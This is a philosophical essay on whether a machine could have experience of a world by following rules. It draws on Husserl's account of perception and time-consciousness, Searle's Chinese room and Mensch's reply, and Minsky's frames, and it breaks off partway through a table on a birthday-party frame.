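# Could a machine have experience of a world by following rules? The phenomenological arguments for and against

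## Husserl's account of perception as synthesis according to rules

Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the point of view of the person who has it. Much of the work of its founder, Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), concerns how people see lasting, solid things when they receive only a stream of partial, changing views. Husserl's explanation was that consciousness combines these views according to rules, with different rules for different kinds of object. Computers also combine data according to rules, so some of his readers have asked whether a machine could have experience of a world by following the right ones.

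Mensch (1991), in *Phenomenology and artificial intelligence*, argued that a machine could have experience of a world by following rules. On Mensch's view, the mind's relation to its objects seems unanalysable only if we leave out time. Once time is included, the relation can be understood as a process of combination according to rules, which machines could carry out as well as people. Others who work from the same texts disagree. 楊 (Yang, 2023), in *人工智慧是否「具有思想」？* ("Does artificial intelligence 'have thought'?"), argues that machines lack the living, bodily perception on which thought depends.

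Neither of them tries to decide the matter by watching what a machine does. Alan Turing's 1950 test did, since a machine passes it if its written conversation passes for a person's. Mensch (2006) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Phenomenology of Flesh* that Turing saw "little point" in dressing such a machine in artificial flesh, because he wanted a sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. But a test of output can't show whether a machine has experience. For that, one has to look at how an experience comes about. If a program is asked which number lies opposite the two on a die, it can produce the answer "five" from a table with six entries, so the answer doesn't show whether a die has ever appeared to the program as a thing with a far side. Conversely, a person who sits quietly looking at a die experiences it but does nothing that an examiner could score.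 楊 thinks Husserl would grant that a machine "can think", judging by its results at arithmetic or chess, but would still deny that outward interaction suffices to show that it "has thought".

### What a viewer sees of a die

A die lies on a table. A viewer faces one corner, looking slightly down, and sees three faces: the 1 on top, the 2 on the left and the 3 on the right. The 6 is underneath, the 5 is opposite the 2, and the 4 is opposite the 3. Husserl also used a die to explain his theory of perception.

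Someone looking at a white die sees a cube with square faces, although what reaches the eye is three lopsided quadrilaterals of different brightness. Husserl called this directedness of an experience at something its *intentionality*, a term he took from his teacher Franz Brentano and that has nothing special to do with intending to act. A perception or a memory can be of a die, and a wish can be for one. The die need not exist, since a person can dream of one. Husserl therefore set aside, as a matter of method, the question of whether the thing is really there, and described only how it appears.

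The brightness and colour that the viewer undergoes belong to what Husserl called hyletic data, or sensory data. Williford, in *Husserl's hyletic data and phenomenal consciousness*, explains that on Husserl's view these data do not represent anything until interpretation "animates" them. The same greyish patch on the right presents a white face if it is interpreted as shadow, and a grey face if it is interpreted as the surface's own colour. The data also help to account for the difference between having the die there in the flesh and merely thinking about it, which interpretation alone could not do. In his later work Husserl warned against assuming at the outset that consciousness consists of such data plus something that binds them together. The description should begin with "a die is in view" and only afterwards look for data in the experience, if it finds any. Anyone who wants to build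 a perceiver out of sensor readings starts instead with the data.

The *noema* of the perception is the die as the viewer takes it to be, white, cubical and within reach. Scholars disagree about what kind of thing a noema is. McIntyre (1986), in *Husserl and the Representational Theory of Mind*, takes its central component to be a meaning through which the perception represents the die. The viewer still looks at the die itself, not at a picture of it, and the noema explains how the experience comes to be about the die.

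### The rule for the die

The die's hidden faces also play a part in what the viewer sees. Otherwise, the viewer would see three squares joined at a corner and would have no reason to be surprised at finding nothing behind them. Husserl uses the term *horizon* for the open set of further experiences of a thing that the present experience leads one to expect. The die's inner horizon consists of its own unseen sides and details, and its outer horizon includes the table, the room and whatever lies beyond the door. The horizon is indefinite but still has some content. Someone who has never handled dice expects the far side to have a surface with some colour and texture but has no specific expectation about its markings, while someone who knows dice expects a five.

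For several views to be views of one die, they must match and also pass into one another without a break. Zahavi, in *Husserl's Phenomenology*, gives Husserl's argument that matching is not enough: the front of one sheet of paper can match the back of another, and people still take them for sides of two sheets. The same is true of two dice from the same box. Husserl thought that viewers can experience the views as continuous only because they also experience their own movement. This felt movement, of the eyes, the head, the hands or the whole body, is called *kinaesthesis*. In *Perception and perceptual sense* (2001 in English), Husserl describes a viewer who runs his eyes over a tree and steps closer and back again while the tree stays as it is. Each appearance depends on a movement in a regular way, and the regularities together make up the rule for the thing. For the die, starting from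 the corner with the one, the two and the three in view, the regularities are roughly as follows.

- If the viewer walks a quarter of the way round the table to the left, then the three goes out of sight and the four appears.
- If the viewer walks a quarter of the way round to the right, then the two goes out of sight and the five appears.
- If the viewer walks halfway round, then the four and the five are in view together and the two and the three are both gone.
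- If the viewer crouches until the top of the die is level with the eyes, then the one flattens to a line and vanishes.
- If the viewer lifts the die overhead without turning it, then the six appears.
- If the viewer steps closer, then the visible faces grow and keep their arrangement.
- If the viewer goes back the same way, then the earlier faces return in reverse order.
- If the viewer keeps still, then nothing changes.

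The condition about keeping still matters because the same series of appearances can present either a resting die to a walking viewer or a turning die to a resting one. The viewer's felt movement, or its absence, determines which. If the three slips away and the four comes round while the viewer has not moved, the die is turning.

We can write the rule more compactly in notation that is not Husserl's. Let $p$ be the viewer's position, $k$ a movement, and $F(p,k)$ the set of appearances that the die allows after that movement. To perceive the die as a die is, in part, to expect the next appearance $a$ to fall within $F(p,k)$. $F$ gives a set rather than a single appearance because the expectation is partly open. For the novice, the set contains faces with all sorts of markings, and for the dice player perhaps only one face. Readers of Husserl dispute whether anyone could write such a rule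 without mentioning solids and sides, but the claim that there is a rule is close to the centre of his theory. He held that any object points to a rule that governs all the other possible experiences of it. Numbers and melodies have rules too, though these differ from the die's because a number has no far side and a melody has no colour. Husserl used the term *synthesis* for the combining of many appearances into the experience of one object under such a rule.

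When the viewer walks round to the right and the five appears, the appearance *fulfils* the expectation. It usually also fills in details the expectation had left open, such as a scratch across the five. When $a$ falls outside $F(p,k)$, the result is *disappointment*, which comes in degrees. If the viewer finds a second two where the five should be, the thing is still a die, though a misnumbered one. If there is only a hollow, the viewer has been looking at a shell, and now takes the earlier views as views of a shell too. Husserl's own example is a figure that looks like a man until touch shows it to be a mannequin. While the doubt lasts, there is some evidence for both readings. 楊 reports that Husserl thought the thing itself then settles the matter, because the perceiver follows whichever reading the further appearances support. The room around the figure remains the same room throughout,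 and this stability of the whole while its parts are corrected is a large part of what Husserl meant by experience of a *world*.

The process can never be completed, because however long the viewer walks round the die, there will be distances, angles and lighting conditions still to try. For this reason Husserl, in *Self-giving in perception* (2001 in English), called outer perception a constant pretension. It presents the whole object, although no actual series of views could show all of it.

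The philosopher Søren Overgaard notes that nobody seriously denies that humans and animals nearly always see by moving about; the dispute is over whether seeing requires movement, as Husserl and later Maurice Merleau-Ponty believed. The if-then conditions require only a record of which movement took place, which a camera on a motor could supply. Kinaesthesis as Zahavi describes it is more than such a record. It is an awareness of the body from within, as an "I can" rather than as another object in view. Husserl needed this inner awareness because the body is itself a thing in space. If the viewer had to perceive it in the same way as the die, the account would presuppose what it was meant to explain. So a machine could satisfy every condition on the list, and a follower of Husserl could still ask whether it moves in the relevant sense or only registers that it has been somewhere.

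### Synthesis without attention

People perceive a table without reciting rules to themselves. Most of the synthesis happens without attention or decision, and Husserl called this *passive synthesis*. In *Analyses concerning passive and active synthesis*, lectures he gave between 1920 and 1926, he traced it to association and habit. Each perception affects how we see similar things later. Someone who has become familiar with one die immediately sees the next as the same type of thing, with a far side already sketched in, and does not have to remember the first.

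楊 gives the example of a traffic light. In Taiwan a red light changes directly to green. In Germany a yellow comes in between, and it breaks the rhythm of a pedestrian newly arrived from Taiwan who is already leaning forward to cross. After a few such interruptions the pedestrian's body waits for the yellow by itself. The pedestrian expected green before thinking about it, felt the disappointment partly in the muscles, and corrected the expectation without deciding to. The pedestrian's wish to cross also mattered. Husserl thought that similarity helps determine which habits a new experience awakens, but that interest, feeling and drive matter more. Machine learning can extract the same regularities from data, but 楊 thinks it differs because a person's expectations grow out of one another within a single life, whereas a system that models them compares examples from outside. This claim is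 hard to assess, because a system that revises its expectations as it goes also has a history of a kind. The claim needs an account of what makes a history belong to the one who has it.

Husserl distinguished passive synthesis from active synthesis, in which a person counts, compares or infers and so produces something new, such as a sum or a proposition. Active synthesis always works on objects that passive synthesis has already supplied, such as the dice a person counts.

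### The melody and the threefold present

Walking round a table takes time, and the account so far has assumed that the viewer's earlier views are still available when the later ones arrive. Husserl used the example of a melody to work out how this is possible. *Intuition, mélodie, temporalité* (Gailhac, 2021) shows that he developed his explanation against three rival accounts. Brentano held that the hearer grasps the melody in an instant, the psychologist William Stern appealed to a stretch of "presence-time", and Alexius Meinong held that consciousness of the whole comes only afterwards.

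Having experiences one after another is not enough to experience their succession. *Inner (Time-)Consciousness* (Zahavi, 2010) places this problem at the start of Husserl's inquiry. If hearing a tune consisted only of hearing one note and then the next, each hearing would end before the next began, and nobody would hear a tune. Adding another act that surveys these hearings doesn't help, because that act would also take time and a further act would be needed to survey it.

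In the key of C, "Frère Jacques" opens with the notes C, D, E, C. Husserl found three aspects in a listener's experience at the moment the E sounds. *Primal impression* is the awareness of the E as now. *Retention* is the awareness of the D as just past and of the first C as a little further past. *Protention* is the anticipation of what comes next. A listener who knows the tune expects the C, while anyone else expects only that the line will continue somehow. When the C sounds, the listener retains the E as just past, and the earlier notes recede further into the past. An F sharp instead would startle even a listener with no musical training, which is good evidence that the protention was there. None of the three aspects occurs alone. The primal impression in particular is an abstraction, since no one ever hears only the present instant.

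Consciousness retains the D as past, though the D itself is gone. If the D still sounded in the mind while the E sounded, even as a faint echo, the listener would hear a chord. Zahavi makes the same point with a pedestrian crossing the street, who would fill the whole stretch already walked if the earlier positions stayed visible. To reach this view, Husserl had to give up an earlier theory of his own. In lectures of 1905 he had supposed that the mind holds several contents at once and interprets one as now and others as past or to come. He later asked how contents that all exist together could make anyone aware of one thing after another, and found no answer.

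Retention is also not memory in the usual sense, though Husserl first called it "fresh memory" and "primary memory" (Rodemeyer, 2006, *Husserl's development of retention*), which makes the two easy to confuse. If the listener calls the tune to mind the next morning, that is *recollection*, a separate act that one can begin at will and break off, and that brings back something that is over. Recollection runs through the melody again, and each remembered note has its own remembered past and future around it. Retention is part of the hearing itself. It is not an act that the listener performs, and without it the listener would have heard no tune to recollect.

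The most obscure part of the theory is what retention, primal impression and protention are, and whether they themselves happen at some time. Husserl admitted that here "we get entangled in the most peculiar difficulties". On Zahavi's reading, Husserl's considered view was that together they first give "past", "present" and "future" a sense for anyone, and that they are not three events, either successive or simultaneous. Perceiving the die involves the same structure. As the viewer walks left, the face showing three passes out of sight and into retention, and becomes part of the far side of the thing now in view. Without retention, every step would present a new object.

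### Kant, and perception before judgement

Husserl took from Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) the idea that a mere succession of sensations would not amount to experience of an object, because something has to combine them according to rules. He credited Kant with seeing that the understanding works openly when it states laws and out of sight when it shapes the everyday surroundings that people take for granted. The two disagree about where this ordering begins. For Kant, the smallest unit of knowledge is a judgement, such as "the die is white", which already involves concepts. 楊 argues that Husserl finds this unit in perception. A viewer attends to the die as a whole, then to its whiteness while still keeping the die in mind. The whiteness then counts as belonging to the die, before the viewer has a word for either. Husserl found the first form of "is" in this shift of attention. He also complained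 that Kant had inferred the mind's operations from what science requires of them when he should have described them, so readers could not check the result against experience.

Husserl meant his descriptions to hold for any perceiver, not only human beings. In a passage from his 1925 lectures that McIntyre quotes, he says that counting must have the same structure whether people, angels, devils or gods do it, and he extends the point to the experience of objects of every kind. So the theory does not exclude a machine merely because of its material. But the passage is about beings that really do count or perceive, so it does not settle whether a machine running the rule for the die is perceiving, which is what the two sides dispute. In the same lectures Husserl warned against expecting a science of the mind to look like mathematics.

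### Having a world and understanding one

Having a world is different from understanding one. To *have a world* is for things to appear to one as lasting and connected, such as the die on its table and the table in its room. (Martin Heidegger, who had been Husserl's assistant, thought that things must also matter to the one they appear to.) To *understand a world* is to be able to grasp and justify what one takes to be so. A small child who reaches around a toy die and is startled to find it hollow already has a world in which things have far sides, but cannot give an account of them. An adult who says that the hidden face is a five can defend the claim by explaining that opposite faces of a die add up to seven, or by turning the die over. 楊 finds a similar distinction in Mensch, between being able to calculate and being able to give reasons for the calculation.

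The child shows that one can have a world without yet understanding it. It is harder to say whether something could understand a world without having one, for example by giving good reasons about dice when no die had ever appeared to it. Husserl would have denied this, since he thought that reasons about things like dice must ultimately lead back to an experience in which the thing itself is there to see.

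## The Chinese room and Mensch's reply that intentionality is a process in time

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) described a man who experiences the world in the ordinary way and gives good answers about restaurants in a language he doesn't understand. Searle used the case to argue that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Mensch replied to Searle in a 1991 article subtitled "Husserl learns Chinese".

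### The man in the room

Searle directed his argument at a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) objected to strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the stories and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to weak AI, his term for using such programs as tools to study the mind.

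Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and doubts he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He receives three batches of Chinese symbols, with English instructions for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another and for handing certain symbols back. The instructions are formal, by which Searle meant that he can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they take what he hands back as answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English about hamburgers. He answers questions about these equally well, but in English he knows what he is writing about.

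In the thought experiment, Searle gives equally good answers in English and Chinese but understands only the English, so understanding must involve more than giving good answers. A computer running Schank's program has nothing that Searle lacks when he follows the instructions. Searle concluded that the computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he has of German.

In January 1990 Searle presented the argument to the readers of *Scientific American*, this time as a deduction from three premises:

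- Programs are syntactic. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
- Minds have semantic contents. Thoughts are about things.
- Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Handling symbols by their shape does not give them a meaning.

It follows that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind. Few people dispute what Searle says about programs or about thoughts, so the argument depends on whether the room shows that syntax is not sufficient for meaning. Paul and Patricia Churchland, who replied in the same issue, thought it did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises their parallel case, in which someone waves a magnet, sees no light and decides that Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light must be false. The Churchlands agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but thought we know too little about how meaning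 arises to draw a general lesson from this case.

Searle thought that meaning arises from biology. He took it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, and inferred that any machine that thinks must have causal powers equal to the brain's. 楊 reads the 1990 article as requiring that a thinker come from natural evolution, but the 1980 article does not exclude an artificial brain. Searle wrote there that only machines can think, namely brains and whatever else has equivalent internal powers. This condition is hard to apply without knowing which of the brain's powers matter. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, the person would go on talking as before but at some stage would stop meaning anything by it, and it is difficult to say when. *Machines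 of Meaning* (2024) adds that most biologists consider the organisation of living things at least as fundamental as their material. So even if intentionality is biological, it may depend on how the parts work together.

Many critics accepted that the man does not understand Chinese but proposed that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, and he would still not understand Chinese. He also thought the proposal would put minds everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts his example of a stomach, which can also be described as processing information. Others, including Tim Maudlin and David Chalmers, have replied that running the program might create a second mind, separate from the man's. David Cole supports this by noting that if the people outside ask in Chinese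 "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be about Searle.

### Sensors and lunch counters

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary as the classic case for scepticism, and describes the field as deeply divided. A possible remedy for the dictionary problem is to connect some of the symbols to things.

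The robot reply is that if engineers put the computer in a body with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, it could learn what "hamburger" means as a child does, by seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle responded by imagining a ticker tape in the room that prints a stream of digits. The man gets new instructions for using the digits along with the Chinese characters. The digits come from a video camera, but he does not know that, and they help him no more than the characters did. As *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) puts Searle's point, the sensors supply "just more Chinese". Searle did not think it would help to put the computer in the robot's head either, because, as *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) reports, he considered the computer inside the robot to be another Chinese room.

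Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the theory that the mind is a computer, thought Searle had drawn his conclusion too quickly. Fodor agreed that a man reading a tape is the wrong sort of link between a symbol and a hamburger. He argued that this doesn't show every link is wrong, though he admitted that nobody knew what the right one was.

In essays from 2009 and 2012, which 楊 summarises, the phenomenologist Shaun Gallagher argues that meaning could develop out of the syntax if the man left the room and dealt with Chinese speakers in person, sharing their surroundings and community. At a lunch counter, for example, he would soon learn which symbol gets him a hamburger. Tim Crane had already suggested something similar in *The Mechanical Mind*. He added that this concedes something important to Searle, because if meaning depends on contact with the outside world, thinking cannot be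 just symbol manipulation.

Gallagher is probably right about the man, but the man is unusually well equipped to learn. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* points out that he already understands his instructions, wants to learn Chinese, knows that it is a language and knows which world its symbols refer to. He presumably also knows some of the things they refer to, such as hamburgers, from experience. He only needs to connect new symbols to a world he already has. A computer in a robot would also need to acquire the world, and Gallagher's example does not show how it could.

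The Chinese room therefore bears most directly on understanding a language. Searle drew the wider conclusion that running a program is never sufficient for intentionality of any kind, and by 2010 he had extended this to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this extension, since a robot might be conscious in the way a dog is, with beliefs and desires, and understand no language. Mensch replied to the wider conclusion by trying to show how a machine could be directed at things in the first place.

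### Intentionality as an order in time

If Searle is right, Mensch wrote, then intentionality, formally regarded, is an irreducible primitive. A mental state is about something, and we cannot analyse this fact into simpler parts that are not themselves about anything. Mensch replied that intentionality seems irreducible only when we abstract it from time, and that it is really a rule-governed synthesis open to machines and people alike. He later included the argument as chapter 7 of *After Modernity* (1996).

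A sharp photograph of a car does not show whether the car is moving, because motion is a change of position over time. People who had only ever seen photographs might think of motion as a mysterious extra property that some cars have. On Mensch's view, people who find intentionality unanalysable are making the same mistake. At any one instant, the viewer of a die sees three lopsided quadrilaterals, and nothing about them marks them as views of a cube, so it seems that the mind must add their "aboutness" itself. Over several seconds the quadrilaterals change in an orderly way, and for Mensch this order makes them views of a die.

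The steps below reconstruct how such a process could run. They draw on Husserl's theory of time and are not Mensch's own wording. The viewer starts facing the corner where the two is on the left, the three on the right and the one on top, then walks round the table to the right, a quarter of the way at a time.

1. *The earlier view stays on as earlier.* After a quarter of the circle, the viewer has the three and the five in view and retains the view of the two and the three as just past. After another quarter, that first view has receded further. We can write the viewer's state at step $n$ as
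$$S_n = \big(a_n,\; k_n,\; R(S_{n-1})\big),$$
where $a_n$ is the present appearance, $k_n$ is the movement that led to it, and $R$ marks whatever it encloses as just past. By the second step the opening view lies inside two $R$s, so the state itself contains the order of the views.

2. *Like contents join up.* The three belongs to both the first view and the second, though it has moved from the right-hand side to the left. The five belongs to both the second and the third. The one on top belongs to all of them. Husserl thought that such likenesses link contents by association, without anyone's having to compare them.

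3. *The differences follow the movements.* With each quarter of the circle the face on the left disappears, the face on the right takes its place, and a new face comes in on the right. This regularity belongs to the rule $F$ for the die. At the halfway point the five and the four are in view, and neither was visible at the start, but the view in between connects the two.

4. *The series gets a single referent.* One die at rest would account for all the views and for the way they depend on the viewer's movements. Husserl sometimes used the letter X for the one thing to which many appearances belong. X is not another appearance, so nobody could find it by going through the appearances one by one.

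5. *The rule runs ahead.* At the halfway point the viewer expects the four and the two next, and after that the two and the three again. If those faces come, the viewer has returned to the same die. If a hollow comes instead, the viewer revises the rule for the whole series.

On this account, the present view is about this die because of its place in a series that the rule holds together. Two dice from the same box can produce exactly the same image, but the images refer to different dice because each belongs to a different continuous series.

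A camera on a motorised arm, attached to a computer, could perform versions of all five steps. It could keep its frames in order, find what they share, work out how they vary with the arm's movements, and correct its predictions. Mensch concluded that machines can carry out the process in this sense. His conclusion resembles functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how the parts of a system work together, whatever their material. McIntyre quotes Fodor as saying that on this theory people, calculating machines and disembodied spirits could all have mental states. McIntyre also explains that Husserl could not have been a standard functionalist, because standard functionalism defines a mental state by its causes and effects, and Husserl's method sets causal questions aside. Husserl described the structure that an experience must have, but Mensch goes further and claims that a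 machine with the right structure has the experience.

Searle's story alone does not refute that claim. Colin McGinn observes in *Chinese Rooms and Linguistic Knowledge* that the room shows only that grammar is not enough for understanding. It leaves open what would happen if a machine had whatever else the correct theory of understanding requires. Mensch proposes that understanding also requires synthesis in time.

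### Doing the synthesis by hand

Searle could adapt the ticker tape to this proposal. Suppose the slips coming into the room describe what a robot's camera records as the robot circles a die, with one squiggle for each visible face and another for each movement. The man files each slip behind the last. He looks for squiggles that recur, follows the instructions for finding the pattern, and writes down which squiggles should come next. If the die turns out to be hollow, he crosses out his prediction and changes the pattern. He has performed all five steps by hand without knowing that the squiggles describe a die. Searle said of a man who had memorised the Chinese program that the Chinese part of him knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The five steps seem to give the man in the room more knowledge of the same kind.

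Mensch cannot answer the Chinese room argument by saying that synthesis takes time, because the man's filing also takes time, as does running any program. He needs some form of the reply that the system as a whole, or a mind it creates, has what the man lacks. Husserl's theory gives him a better argument for this reply than Searle's critics usually had. The man perceives the slips of paper as lasting things, with backs as well as fronts, because he retains and anticipates his own views of them. Since these are views of slips, we should expect him to perceive slips and not a die, whether or not the robot's data are synthesized into one. His failure to perceive a die is therefore poor evidence about whether the filing amounts to a second synthesis with its own object.

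Mensch's reply blocks Searle's inference from the man to the system, but it does not show that a die appears to anything. For a die to appear to it, the filing system would have to retain the earlier views in Husserl's sense, not merely store them.

### Whether retention presupposes awareness

Retention is awareness of what has just passed, *as* past. A drawer full of slips contains no such awareness. The slips all exist at once, which is the same problem that the contents had in Husserl's abandoned theory of 1905. If the man stamps each slip with its time of arrival, the stamp "10:02" is one more mark in the drawer, as present as the rest. People who can tell the time take it to mean that the slip came in before the one stamped "10:03", but they are then taking the stamp to be about the past, and the process was supposed to explain aboutness.

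The $R$ in the formula above is ambiguous in the same way. If it is a bracket that a machine handles by its shape, a machine can run the process, but Husserl would not have recognised it as retention. If $R$ stands for the awareness that something has just passed, the analysis starts with a kind of intentionality that it does not explain. The analysis might still be good, because seeing a solid object with a far side is more complicated than noticing that a sound has just stopped, and it would be progress to explain the seeing in terms of the noticing. But this would not answer Searle, who could reply that Mensch has found a simpler primitive, which a program also lacks.

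Mensch might instead say that a system retains earlier data when those data alter how it responds to later ones. A listener hears an E as a step up because a D has just sounded. A system whose treatment of the E depended on the D in the right way would not need time stamps or anyone to read them. This is more promising than the drawer, and researchers have built working models of retention. But it is hard to say which kinds of dependence amount to awareness. Footprints in wet sand alter the course of the next wave, and nobody thinks that the beach is aware of the walker. Mensch could rightly say that the footprints follow no rule for an object and give rise to no expectations. He would still have to explain why adding a rule and some expectations should turn the dependence into awareness.

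If Zahavi is right, retention for Husserl is part of what first gives words like "past" a sense, and is not an event at any particular time. This raises a further difficulty for finding retention in a machine, because everything a machine does happens at some time. The same difficulty affects any attempt to find retention in a physical process, including one in a brain.

### Meaning from meaningless sensations

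In the first book of his *Ideas* (1913), Husserl denied that consciousness is a bundle or stream of sensations. He argued that sensations have no meaning in themselves and cannot give meaning to a whole, however they are combined. This is close to Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, applied to sensations such as patches of colour instead of symbols such as Chinese characters. If Husserl was right, a process that only orders camera readings leaves out the interpretation that makes them appearances of a die.

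Mensch's best answer would be that putting the data in order *is* interpreting them. To take the greyish patch on the right of the die as a white face in shadow is to expect it to brighten if someone moves the lamp to that side, whereas to take it as a grey face is to expect it to stay darker than a white face under the same light. If the whole difference between the two interpretations lies in such expectations, a separate act of interpretation would add nothing. Husserl's lectures on passive synthesis give this answer some support, since they attribute much of the organisation that perception needs to association.

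But those lectures also start from contents that already have meaning, because association joins colours and shapes that already stand out for someone and attract that person's interest. An engineer has only the numbers from a camera and must explain how anything comes to stand out for the machine. So Husserl's objection may count against his own early account of sensation and interpretation, but it remains a serious problem for anyone who proposes to build a perceiver from sensor readings.

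### Instance or simulation

A computer model of a storm makes nothing wet, but most people would say that a computer multiplying two numbers really multiplies them. Mensch needs synthesis to be like multiplication, so that a machine that goes through the steps performs a synthesis rather than only modelling one, as it would a storm. Searle would have rejected even the comparison with multiplication because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation.

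Searle's reason rests on his view, held since 1990, that syntax depends entirely on an observer. On this view, nothing in the physics of a machine makes its voltages into symbols. People treat them as symbols, and without people there would be no program. Searle used this view to answer an objection that might otherwise ruin his argument, that a computer cannot have syntax without semantics. The objection arises because, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) quotes him, he granted in 2002 that marks count as syntactic only in relation to some meaning they have.

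This argument is strong against a program that circles an imaginary die inside a computer, because there is no die in the case until someone reads the numbers as faces and movements. It is weaker against a robot with a real die in front of its camera, because whether the next reading matches the robot's prediction depends on the die and the state of the machine, not on how anybody describes them. Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that programs in general are not pure syntax, because they make machines do things, and that these causal consequences give them a "toehold in semantics". It is therefore reasonable to say that the robot really orders its data and does not merely imitate something that does. Whether this is synthesis depends on the definition. For Husserl, synthesis combines many appearances into the *experience* of one object. The robot does the combining, but Boden's argument does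 not show that it has the experience.

Searle wrote in 2010 that whether two systems run the same program does not depend on their physical make-up, so saying that they run it leaves out the brain's specific powers to cause mental processes. Mensch's process must also be abstract for machines and people to share it. If experience depends on something that the shared description omits, a machine could carry out the process and experience nothing. Searle has not shown that experience does depend on such a thing. He took this dependence as a fact about brains and did not say what experience depends on.

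楊 also thinks the machine would lack something, namely habits and motives that have grown up within a single life. Yet 楊 does not think Husserl would have required a thinker to have a natural origin. Husserl knew physical causes affect experience. Wine makes people cheerful, and santonin, a drug once used against worms, makes things look yellow. But the drinker also experiences the change at first hand, and Husserl held that physiology cannot explain how one experience motivates another. He assigned such motivation to what he called spirit, which has its own laws.

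楊 concludes from this that someone might be able to make something that truly has thought if they discovered all the laws by which matter affects matter, mind and matter affect each other, and experiences motivate further experiences, and also understood how these laws work together. It would take more than plastic, wire and steel, and 楊 doubts whether the word "artificial" would still apply, since the result would be alive. So 楊 allows that people could one day make a perceiver, but disagrees with Mensch about whether carrying out a rule-governed process would be enough.

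### Mensch's return to the question in 2011

Twenty years after his reply to Searle, Mensch returned to the subject in *Patocka and artificial intelligence* (2011). Jan Patočka (1907–1977) was a Czech philosopher who had studied with Husserl. He thought Husserl was wrong to trace the appearing of things back to a subject. Mensch explains in *Patočka's Transformation of Phenomenology* (2017) that, for Patočka, appearing is neither a material structure nor a structure of the mind, because material things and minds can both appear. On this view, even the subject is a "result" of appearing, and its presence follows the same rules as everything else's.

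A scientific account of how someone sees the die mentions light, the retina, nerve signals and brain activity. An investigator could in principle observe any of these, so each is itself something that appears. In the 2011 essay, Mensch denies that material processes like these produce the appearing of the world. The argument goes back to a thought experiment by Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716), who imagined a thinking machine so large that one could walk into it as into a mill. Visitors would find parts pushing one another but nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine. A follower of Patočka would say that the visitors' mistake is to look for appearing among the things that appear. Mensch suggests that the problem philosophers regard as the hardest in artificial intelligence may come from this kind of category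 mistake.

How far this conflicts with the 1991 article depends on what the article claimed. If Mensch meant that a die comes to appear to a machine *because* the machine carries out certain steps, then the later essay contradicts the article, since those steps are material processes like any others. If he meant only that experience has an order in time and that a machine's workings can have the same order, then the two are compatible. The later essay even continues the article in part, because Patočka's rules of appearing play part of the role that rules of synthesis played in Husserl. But the weaker claim would not have answered Searle, who never denied that a machine could copy the order of a mental process. The 1991 article claimed that intentionality itself is a process that machines can carry out. On the most natural reading of that claim, Mensch's later view removes the support for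 it.

The later view does not help Searle either. It applies to neurons as much as to computer chips, so it contradicts his premise that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. It also leaves open the possibility that things could appear to a machine. Things appear to people, whose brains are as material as any computer, and if Patočka was right, no description of those brains explains why. A machine that followed Husserl's rules exactly might perceive, but following the rules would not prove that it did.

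## Minsky's frames and the dispute over whether Husserl's rules are formal

Mensch's machine needs a rule for each kind of thing it must perceive, and somebody has to write the rules or find a way for the machine to acquire them. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers tried to write them. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, proposed that a mind makes sense of an ordinary situation by fitting it into a ready-made outline, which he called a frame. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) thought that Husserl had proposed the same idea decades earlier, and that it could not work for either of them.

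### How a frame works

Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) defines a frame as a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, such as being in a certain kind of living room or going to a child's birthday party. The top of the frame is fixed and holds whatever is always true of the situation. The slots below it hold the details that vary. A slot can restrict what may fill it, for instance to people. It normally also has a default, a value the program assumes until it finds a better one. Schank's restaurant script, which Searle attacked, is a structure of the same kind.

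Minsky's first example was a cube with lettered faces, but the die works equally well. The frame for the opening view has the two in its left-hand slot and the three in its right-hand slot. When the viewer walks a quarter of the way round the table to the right, the program switches to a second frame. It moves the three to the left-hand slot, keeps the two in a slot for a hidden face, and looks for a face to fill the right-hand slot, where it finds the five. If the viewer walks back, the program restores the first frame without analysing the scene again. Minsky called a set of frames linked by such movements a *frame system*. The frame system for the die is a written-out version of part of its rule $F$. It also provides for disappointment, because a slot can include advice on which frame to try next if no suitable face appears. Like Husserl, Minsky thought that a scene seems continuous to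 us largely because our expectations keep coming true. He imagined someone who leaves a room, closes the door, opens it again and is shocked to find an entirely different room.

Minsky listed what American children take for granted about a birthday party. Suppose Jane is invited to Jack's party, and the party is at a swimming pool. The frame then changes roughly as follows.

| Part of the frame | Default | After the invitation |
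|---|---|---|
| Occasion (fixed) | Jack's birthday | Jack's birthday |
| Dress | Sunday best | Swimming things |
| Games | Hide and seek, pin the tail on the donkey | Races in the water |
| Food | Cake, ice cream, soda, hot dogs | Cake, ice cream, soda, hot dogs |
| Present | None (Jane must buy it, and Jack must like it) | Still to be chosen |

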